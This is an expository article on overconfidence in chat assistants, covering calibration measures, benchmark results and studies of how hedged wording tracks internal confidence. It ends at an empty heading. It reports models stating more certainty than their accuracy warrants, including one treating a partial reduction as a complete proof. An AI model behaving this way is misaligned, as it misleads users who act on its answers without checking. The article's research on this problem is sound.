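# Overconfidence in chat assistants and why users may prefer confident answers

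## What it means for a chat assistant to be overconfident

A chat assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. An assistant is overconfident when it conveys more certainty than its accuracy warrants. For example, an assistant that is right nine times in ten is overconfident if it presents every answer as beyond doubt. An assistant that gets a third of its answers wrong, but flags those answers as doubtful, is inaccurate without being overconfident.

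In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave several chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, publisher and date. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it appears" in only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. Newer models have since replaced the one tested, but its results illustrate overconfidence.

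### How an assistant conveys certainty

An assistant's certainty can appear in four places, only three of which users see. The hidden one is internal probability. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read the probabilities of the letters A to D and take the highest as the model's confidence. This works less well for free text, where a word's probability depends on phrasing as well as truth. Researchers usually ask the same question many times instead and count how often the answers agree. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, sampled ten answers per question for this purpose.

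Stated confidence is the probability an assistant gives for its own answer when a user asks for a number, such as "80%". Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds to a reader, even without a number. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates expressed confidence with one answer in three forms. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement. "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" adds a booster, a phrase that raises expressed confidence. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" adds a hedge, which lowers it. Many papers call boosters "strengtheners" and hedges "weakeners". The assistant also chooses between answering and abstention, which means declining or saying "I don't know".

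These channels can indicate different levels of confidence in the same answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Vanuatu, which is Port Vila, and the assistant replies, "The capital of Vanuatu is Luganville." When asked the same question twenty times, the assistant answers Luganville eleven times and Port Vila nine times, which puts its internal confidence at 55%. When the user asks for its confidence as a percentage, it writes 90%. Its original reply has no hedge, so it reads as settled fact, and the assistant did not abstain even though its repeated answers split almost evenly.

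The numbers in that example are invented, but experiments have found each of the mismatches. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compared the wording of answers with their consistency across repeated attempts in five models from Google and OpenAI. Under an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, even on questions where their repeated answers contradicted one another. Telling them to hedge when uncertain did produce hedges, but these matched the models' consistency only weakly. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average gaps of 25 to 60 percentage points between stated confidence and internal probability on the same hard multiple-choice questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models with a rising penalty for wrong answers. Their stated confidence stayed about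 as well calibrated as before, but they failed to use it to decide when to abstain.

It makes little sense to call a model overconfident without specifying how its confidence is measured. Terranova and her co-authors tested 23 variants of fairly small, openly available models on multiple-choice questions. Internal probabilities matched accuracy best and stated percentages matched it worst, with repeated sampling and hedged wording in between. When the models wrote free-form answers instead of choosing from options, hedged wording matched accuracy better than internal probabilities did. A model's replies can mislead readers about its reliability even when another measure of its confidence is informative.

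### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. In symbols, for every confidence level *c*,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

Overconfidence has to be judged over a batch of answers. A single answer given at 80% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that the 80% was a mistake. Researchers often plot accuracy against confidence in a reliability diagram. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below it mark groups of answers that were right less often than their confidence implied. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used these diagrams for image and text classifiers.

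Three numbers summarise the diagram or add to it. For *N* answers, let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer *i*, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, when the result is positive:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

A negative result means underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands, ignoring its direction. With $n_b$ answers in band *b*,

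$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where acc(*b*) is the accuracy in the band and conf(*b*) the average confidence. The Brier score needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Take an assistant that gives 100 answers, 60 of them at 95% and 40 at 60%.

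| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | +15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | −5 points |
| All | 100 | 74 | 74% | +7 points |

Mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81. Accuracy is 0.74, so overconfidence is 0.07. ECE uses the absolute values of the two gaps, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. For the Brier score, each right answer at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total over all 100 answers is 20.15, so the score is about 0.20. The twelve wrong answers at 95% account for more than half of that total.

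The signed average (0.07) is lower than ECE (0.11) because the assistant was too sure of one group of answers and slightly too unsure of the other, and these errors partly cancel in the signed average. They can also cancel completely. If 33 of the 40 answers at 60% had been right instead of 26, accuracy would have been 0.81, the same as mean confidence. Overconfidence would then be zero, while ECE would rise to 0.18. The signed average alone would make the assistant look perfectly calibrated, although one in five of its near-certain answers was wrong.

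ECE has the reverse weakness, since it shows that confidence is off but not in which direction. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both ECE and the signed gap for its models, which were overconfident on some question sets and underconfident on others. ECE also depends on where the confidence bands are drawn. With a single band covering everything, it shrinks to the size of the signed gap.

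Confidence can have a low ECE and still not be useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that constant confidence can have an ECE of zero. If an assistant attached "74%" to each of the 100 answers, its ECE would be zero, but a user would not learn which answers to check. The Brier score helps here. The constant 74% scores 0.192, while stating 80% for the first group and 65% for the second, which also gives zero ECE, scores a better 0.187 because it separates the better answers from the worse. The margin is small because the two groups differ little in accuracy. Even the constant 74% beats the original assistant's 0.20, because that assistant lost more by overstating its confidence in the top group than it gained by sorting its answers.

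### Scoring a plain statement

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that all of these formulas take two inputs for each answer, a confidence score and a verdict on whether the answer was right. A plain statement such as "The capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" can be marked wrong, but it has no confidence score $c_i$ to put in the formula.

Readers nevertheless take a plain statement as certain. Zhou and her co-authors showed 25 people trivia questions about obscure capitals, together with the opening words of a reply from a fictional assistant. The participants never saw the answer and had to decide whether to rely on the assistant or look the answer up later. They relied on the assistant nearly 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty, nearly 90% when it was a plain statement, and about 10% when it was hedged. The 90% measures how often participants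 relied on the assistant, not how likely they thought the answer was to be correct, so it cannot simply stand in for the missing number.

One way to measure how confident a reply sounds is to ask what readers infer from it. Yona and her co-authors define a claim's decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to it being true, judging from the reply alone. They had a language model make that judgment, and its scores broadly agreed with a survey of how people read probability words. But readers differ a good deal, and Ulmer and colleagues review research showing that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Terranova and colleagues therefore asked annotators for a lower and an upper bound on how likely the assistant seemed to think its answer was. The bounds for English phrases were about 23 points apart on average, and the researchers fitted a probability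 distribution to each phrase instead of a single value.

Measured overconfidence depends heavily on the confidence level assigned to a plain statement. Suppose the assistant in the worked example had given all 100 answers as plain statements, and 74 were right. Overconfidence is 0.21 if readers take a plain statement to mean 95% confidence, but only 0.01 if they take it to mean 75%. The assistant's answers are the same in both cases, so expressed overconfidence depends partly on how readers interpret them. Researchers studying it therefore have to measure that interpretation as well as whether the answers are true.

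### Preference, trust, reliance and satisfaction

In everyday talk, "liking" an assistant can also refer to several different responses to a confident reply. A preference is a person's choice between two replies or assistants. Satisfaction is how pleased someone is with an exchange, whether or not they have another to compare it with. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as observable behaviour. Reliance here means acting on an answer without checking it. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice.

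*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that students' behaviour towards an assistant did not match their stated attitude to it. The students discussed five reasoning questions with the assistant and learned the correct answer after each conversation. In one condition, the researchers had the assistant argue for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. Students in this condition later rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, and they liked it less than students liked an assistant that had always been right. Yet 61% of them adopted its answer in the fifth conversation, compared with the roughly 40% who would have switched by guessing.

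That last question was one the student had felt least sure about. In a later experiment, the final question was one that participants had answered correctly and with high confidence, and the always-wrong assistant persuaded only 21% of them, which was not clearly more than chance. Distrust therefore protected people who had a firm view of their own, but it did much less for people without one, and people who ask an assistant for information usually don't have one. The earlier experiment also didn't measure preference in the strict sense, because each student used only one assistant and couldn't compare it with another.

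Trust and reliance can also differ for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI systems more, because these were available at any hour and nobody would see their mistakes. Preference can also depend on what the choice is for. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants who read sample advice tended to prefer an adviser that shared their reasons over one that made the same decisions, but this preference weakened when they chose an adviser for new tasks. A finding that people pick the more confident of two replies would therefore not show whether they believe it, act on it or are glad of it a week later.

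Preferences are especially important because developers use them to train assistants. People compare pairs of replies, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives higher scores to the kind of reply they preferred. Developers then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. If the people comparing replies tend to mark down hedged answers, the assistant can learn to leave the hedges out.

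Three questions remain: how much overconfidence current assistants show, both in the numbers they state and in their wording; whether users prefer it; and, if they do, why. Users may have a lasting rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. They may be drawing a sensible inference from how other people talk, or they may have grown used to assistants that always sound sure.

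## How often stated confidence exceeds accuracy on test questions

Assistants that give a probability that their own answers are right tend to overestimate it on hard questions and underestimate it on easy ones. Michael and colleagues showed this with six question sets and 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On multiple-choice questions, they prompted each model to reason briefly, pick an answer and give the probability that each option was right.

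The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Weighting every question equally lowers these figures to about 81% and 72%, based on the paper's per-model results, but the gap is still nine points. The gap varies far more between question sets, as these averages over the 11 models show.

| Question set | Task | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91% | 96% |
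| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a given answer is right | 69% | 52% |

Difficulty also depends on the model. GPT-4o solved 36% of the logic puzzles with a stated confidence of 86%, while OpenAI's o3 solved 97% with a stated confidence of 82%. On HaluEval, the researchers showed each model a list of answers, about half of them fabricated, and presented every one as the model's own earlier answer. The average stated probability that an answer was correct was 96% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54% for o3, close to the actual share of 52%.

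### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists described the same pattern in people in the 1970s and named it the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder and turns into underconfidence when they are easy. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, regression to the mean. Difficulty directly affects accuracy, but it affects confidence only as far as the person or model notices it, so confidence stays closer to its average than accuracy does.

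An assistant can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be overconfident on hard questions. In a hypothetical test, half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the assistant gets 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right. If it can't tell them apart, the best it can do is state 75% confidence in every answer. That matches its overall accuracy, but it is 20 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. Real models can partly tell hard questions from easy ones, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

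A hard-easy effect is therefore weak evidence of a general tendency to overclaim. It also makes the average gap between confidence and accuracy depend on how many hard questions the testers chose. Michael and colleagues accept that hard questions produced part of their nine-point gap, but they think another contributor is that a model can lack a relevant fact without any signal that it is missing.

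Comparing whole question sets is a rough way to study difficulty, because the sets also differ in subject and format. The researchers built LifeEval to vary only difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and the age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A guess for a man who has already reached 80 is almost certain to be within 20 years, while a guess for someone whose sex is the only known fact will usually be off by more than one year.

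US government life tables supply the true probability. For a guess *k*, a margin of *r* years, sex *s* and age already reached *a*, it is

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s),$$

where $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that someone who has reached age *a* will live to age *i*, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance that a person who reaches age *i* dies at that age. The researchers compared each stated probability with this figure, so no model gained or lost from one person's luck. The best possible guesses would fall within the margin 56.8% of the time on average.

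With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence was 34.2%, but their true chance of being correct was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, stated confidence rose to 80.5% and the true chance rose to 92.0%, so confidence increased with the margin but by too little.

Some models barely lowered their confidence as difficulty rose. The researchers measured how much overconfidence increased with each added point of difficulty. A slope of 1 means confidence stayed the same while the chance of success fell, and a slope of 0 means confidence fell by the same amount as the chance of success. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and its stated confidence averaged about 80% whatever the margin. The six ordinary chat models averaged a slope of 0.73. The five reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17. Their guesses were hardly better than the chat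 models' (54% against 53%), but their expected calibration error was 0.04 against 0.15.

The models may have memorized the life tables, which are public, and this could explain part of that advantage. An automated judge found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test because only one of its 751 answers showed such signs. On the 692 answers where the judge found no trace of the tables, Claude's slope was still 0.18 and its calibration error 0.04. This suggests that at least one reasoning model tracked difficulty well without reciting the tables.

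### Newer models

The best models released since then are no longer overconfident on every kind of test. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions were about objects moving in space, a quarter needed precise arithmetic, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest asked about things no one could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt explained that a confidence of 100 meant complete certainty and 25 meant a random guess among four options.

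An assistant that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. Some of the results follow.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
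| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and the volunteer got about the same share of questions right, but the model's Brier score (lower is better) was twice as high because its confidence was a much weaker guide to which answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better by stating 50% confidence every time. Its stated confidence was nearly always either near 25% or above 80%, and the answers it gave with high confidence were often wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was underconfident in all four categories.

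Successive Claude Opus releases improved from 0.191 (version 4.1) to 0.149 and then 0.103. Release date doesn't reliably predict scores across a whole product range, though, since Flash-Lite was among the newest models tested. The table is also not enough to show whether models now beat people. The two leaders finished 0.002 ahead of the volunteer, but their own scores varied by more than that between runs, and one volunteer is weak evidence about people in general.

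Good calibration on one kind of task may not carry over to another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Luis Sánchez of the company Toryx tested models as agents that could search files and run code before answering. Sánchez wrote 41 questions about an invented collection of finance and insurance documents and ran each three times on six models. In one condition, the folder held only the documents that contained the answer. In the other, it also held many irrelevant ones.

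With the clean folder, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its mean confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. With the cluttered folder, its accuracy fell to 78.9% while its mean confidence fell by less than a point, so its overconfidence grew from about 16 points to 19. Claude Fable 5's overconfidence grew from about 2 points to 8. Its highest confidence ratings were fairly accurate, but answers it rated between 80% and 89% were right only about 65% of the time with both folders.

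Sánchez also ran a simpler quiz, in which models read values off pictures of charts and tables. Fable 5's stated confidence was 89% and its accuracy was 97%. Models from Alibaba, Meta and xAI were also underconfident. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, joint leader on ConfidenceBench, was overconfident, with a stated confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 84%. So the hard-easy effect persists in models from the second half of 2026, and a model that is well calibrated on one test may not be on another.

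In the cluttered condition, the six models gave 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, and in 120 of them (72%) that confidence was 80 or higher. This percentage depends heavily on the grading, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". A provisional regrading removed many of the supposed errors and lowered the share to about 50%. The same fault would exaggerate the overconfidence figures above. High-confidence errors remained common under every grading that Sánchez tried, but the exact rates are rough because there were only 41 questions.

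### When a model can decline to answer

In the tests so far, a model had to commit to an answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, lets it abstain. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 factual questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models get no search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts the replies into correct (*C*), partially correct (*P*), incorrect (*I*) and abstained (*A*). The main score is

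$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{C - I}{C + P + I + A}.$$

A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it. Ignoring partial answers, if a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected gain from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so it should answer whenever *p* is above one half.

In 2025 the best of 36 models scored 4.8, and only three scored above zero. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

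The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{I}{P + I + A}.$$

The rate is the percentage of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and admissions of ignorance. As a model learns more, it gives fewer such responses, so a small number of wrong answers can become a large percentage of them.

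Fable 5.2, for example, has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of all questions answered incorrectly, so the model answered 79 − 67 = 12% incorrectly. It failed to give a correct answer to 100 − 79 = 21% of questions, so its hallucination rate should be about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%, though rounding in the two published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%. Of its answers that were either right or wrong, about 13% were wrong, so reading "57%" as the share of its answers that are false would be far off.

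Published figures for the older question set provide a check. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5.1 with a net score of 43, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its accuracy as 67.2%. The same steps yield 24.2% incorrect out of 32.8% not correct, a rate of 74%, compared with the published 72.6%. The published rate implies a net score of 43.4, which rounds to the listed 43, so the method holds up.

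A model with a lower hallucination rate does not necessarily give fewer wrong answers. On the same older questions, Jackson and colleagues found a rate of 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 73% for Fable 5.1. But the rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and Haiku answered just 16% correctly. Haiku was therefore wrong on 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all questions, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also gave four times as many correct answers.

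A perfectly calibrated assistant can also have a high hallucination rate. An assistant that is 79% sure of every answer, and right 79% of the time, should answer every question under these rules. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because it would never abstain on the questions it got wrong. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. The lowest rates on the current leaderboard are 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

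The rate shows only how often a model abstains when it lacks the right answer. Fable 5.2 appears to do so less than half the time, even though the prompt tells it that abstaining is better than a mistake. A user deciding how far to trust an answer needs a different figure, the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The benchmark collects no probabilities, so neither figure measures overconfidence directly.

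### Forecasts for unsolved problems

One of the largest gaps between confidence and success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved spaces. They told it to choose conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions, and to give a probability for each. The model then spent up to three weeks on the list, with web access, computing tools and parallel copies of itself.

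The researchers dropped eight conjectures that had already been settled and five with faulty wording. For the remaining 87, the mean forecast was 61.7%, which implied that the model would resolve about 54. It resolved nine (10.3%) in three weeks, with proofs checked in the Lean proof language. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every problem would have scored.

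| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts were still useful for ranking problems. In random pairs of one resolved and one unresolved problem, the resolved one had the higher forecast 71% of the time, counting ties as half. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly and wrongly treated a promising reduction, which turns a problem into a simpler one, as a complete proof.

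The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more. This selection might have produced the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, depending on how its forecasts were wrong.

Selection does not bias calibrated forecasts. If 60% of the problems rated at 60% get solved, discarding every problem rated below 50% leaves that rate unchanged. A calibrated forecaster would have solved about 54 of these 87 problems, however it selected them.

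The gap can't be mainly due to the model padding its list with problems near the threshold. The model had to find 100 problems above the threshold, and may have raised its forecasts for doubtful ones to 50% to fill the quota. The 42 problems rated between 50% and 59% are the most likely to have been raised this way. Without them, 45 problems remain, with a mean forecast of 70% and seven solved, or 16%. The gap is then 55 points, slightly wider than the original 51.

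Noise is harder to rule out as an explanation. Suppose the model's forecasts were too high for some problems and too low for others, but correct on average over every problem it considered. Keeping only the high forecasts would then select for overestimates, which is regression to the mean again. But the model solved 45 fewer problems than its 87 forecasts implied, so for the errors to cancel, the problems it passed over would have to include 45 more solvable ones than it estimated. For instance, it could have rejected 150 problems and underrated its chance of solving each by 30 percentage points. Nothing in the study suggests that the model passed over so many solvable problems, but the study can't exclude it because the researchers collected no forecasts below 50%. They could test this by having the model forecast and attempt a random sample of open problems, including those it rates as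 hopeless.

Selection therefore limits how far the 51-point gap applies beyond this list. If the model gives itself a 5% chance on most open problems and solves 5% of them, its average overconfidence across the field could be small. A mathematician who asked it for promising problems would still have received forecasts about six times too high. The study also did not report how much work went into each problem, so part of the gap may come from attempts that received less work than the forecasts assumed.

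### From test questions to ordinary chat

Michael and colleagues asked for an honest estimate in their prompt, ConfidenceBench explained what the numbers meant, and AA-Omniscience told models that giving no answer was better than giving a wrong one. Someone who asks a chat assistant about a medicine or a tax rule usually does none of this. The results therefore show what an assistant can report about its own reliability when prompted, which may be more than it reports unprompted.

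The scoring also doesn't measure hedging, which is the kind of doubt a chat user would see. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies in which a model said "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of giving a usable answer, because they had no rule for scoring them. ConfidenceBench treats an expression of uncertainty without a chosen option as a refusal and records it as a random guess at 25%. Both choices make sense in a test of numerical confidence.

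The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on these test questions can't be generalized to everyday use, because it depends on how hard the questions are (the hard-easy effect) and none of the question sets is a representative sample of what people ask assistants. If most everyday questions are easy, the average stated confidence might even be too low. Errors would still be concentrated in the hard questions, where users are least able to notice them.

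A model may give well-calibrated confidence scores and still write overconfident prose. Claude Opus 4.6 understated its accuracy on ConfidenceBench, but its ordinary replies could still sound more certain than they should. Researchers have to examine the wording of those replies to find out.

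## How confidently assistants word their answers in everyday use

Most chat replies don't give a percentage for confidence, so readers can judge it only from the wording. To study that wording, researchers need to score how sure a reply sounds. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had 14 people rate the assertiveness of 800 texts, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments, scientific writing and explanations written by a language model. An individual rater's scores typically correlated at about 0.7 with the group average, so people agree broadly but not closely on how assertive a text sounds.

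Rating thousands of replies by hand is too slow, so most studies have a language model grade how confident the wording sounds and check a sample of its scores against people's. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a scale from 0 to 1 and some sample scores. These included 0.689 for a sentence about where someone was "probably" born, 0.506 for one that put the odds at "about even", and 1 for the plain statement "The answer is 100". On short answers containing common hedges, the grader's scores correlated at 0.88 with survey ratings of the same hedges.

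Automatic graders vary widely in how well their ratings of confident wording match human ratings. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested the grading method from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) on 300 short answers with added hedges. Its correlation with human ratings was only 0.21. A different model and prompt raised this to 0.67. On the 800 longer texts from Ghafouri and colleagues, the new grader reached 0.68, about as close to the average human rating as a single human rater comes.

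Two of the grading methods also give an assistant no credit for saying that it doesn't know. Gani and colleagues tell the grader to give the maximum score to a reply that avoids the question, so "not enough information" counts as fully assertive. Liu and colleagues leave such replies out.

### Scoring one answer

A wording score is most useful alongside a measure of the model's internal confidence. *MetaFaith* compares the two claim by claim. Suppose a user asks about Marie Tharp, who mapped the ocean floor, and the assistant replies, "Marie Tharp was an American geologist, probably born in 1922." The scores below are invented, except the 0.69 for "probably", which comes from the sample scores above.

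The grader splits the reply into two claims, one about Tharp's profession and one about the year of birth. It then scores the decisiveness of each, meaning how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true, judging from the wording alone. The claim about profession is a plain statement and scores 1, while the claim about the year of birth scores 0.69.

Next, the researchers ask the model the same question 20 more times, and a grader checks each new reply against the two claims. A reply that supports a claim counts as 0, one that contradicts it counts as 1, and one that does neither counts as 0.5. Internal confidence is 1 minus the average of these scores. All 20 replies support the claim that Tharp was an American geologist, so confidence in that claim is 1. For the birth year, six replies support 1922, ten give another year, and four don't give one. The average is (10 + 4 × 0.5) ÷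 20 = 0.6, so confidence is 0.4.

| Claim | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American geologist | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Born in 1922 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The faithfulness of the reply is 1 minus the average gap. For *N* claims with decisiveness $d_n$ and internal confidence $c_n$,

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |d_n - c_n|.$$

Here *F* = 1 − 0.29 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.86. Without the word "probably", the second gap would be 0.6 and the score would fall to 0.70.

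This calculation does not depend on whether the claims are true. Tharp was born in 1920, so the second claim is wrong, but the score would be the same if it were right. If all 20 replies had given 1922, stating that year without hedging would have been perfectly faithful. A model that is consistently wrong can therefore have a high faithfulness score and still be badly overconfident.

To score a whole question set, Liu and colleagues sort the replies into ten bands by internal confidence, average the faithfulness in each band and give every band equal weight. Otherwise, an assistant that never hedged would score well on easy questions, because it is usually sure of its answers to them. Under this scoring it gets about 0.5, because its wording matches its confidence in the top band but hardly at all in the bottom one.

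*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the scores of current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 and describes 0.5 as the score for wording that is unrelated to confidence. An assistant that always sounds certain would score 0.5, but other uninformative wording can score higher. If an assistant worded every answer as an even bet, the average gap between its wording and its confidence would be 0.25, and its score would be 0.75. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that an assistant's wording follows its confidence, since always sounding moderately unsure could also produce it.

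### How closely wording follows internal confidence

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and early 2025 on ten question sets. Under an ordinary prompt, the models' average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many replies contained no hedge at all, and average decisiveness was close to 1 even where a model's repeated answers conflicted. They then tried four short instructions to express uncertainty, but even with the best one for each question set, the averages reached only 0.50 to 0.62. Longer prompts that told the models to reflect on their own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

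Techniques for matching confidence to accuracy did not always help. One technique has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before it states its confidence. This lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.21 on a set of trivia questions.

Gani and colleagues extended the method to seven openly available reasoning models and ordinary chat models. They scored each step of the reasoning a model wrote before its final answer, and they estimated its internal confidence in three ways: from its activations, from the probabilities of its words, and from how often it continued consistently when restarted from the same point.

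The models worded their working fairly decisively even on questions they nearly always got wrong. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 63% of a set of competition mathematics problems, with an average decisiveness of 0.83. On a set of very hard expert questions it got 6% right, and its decisiveness was still 0.68. QwQ-32B, a larger model, went from 87% accuracy to 11%, while its decisiveness fell from 0.75 to 0.55. Both models' wording became more cautious as the questions got harder, but their decisiveness fell much less than their accuracy.

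Training a model to reason can also make it more hesitant without lowering its internal confidence. The researchers compared an ordinary Llama model with a version trained on long worked solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the trained version questioned and corrected itself more often in its working. Decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while internal confidence, measured from activations, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The result may not apply to final answers, which can be blunt even after pages of hesitant working.

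The three measures of internal confidence also disagreed. Across whole pieces of working, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on word probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence based on restarts. Whether these models express their confidence faithfully therefore depends on which measure researchers use. The kind of prompt that worked best in *MetaFaith* made almost no difference to faithfulness under any of the three measures.

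### The same hedge on different questions

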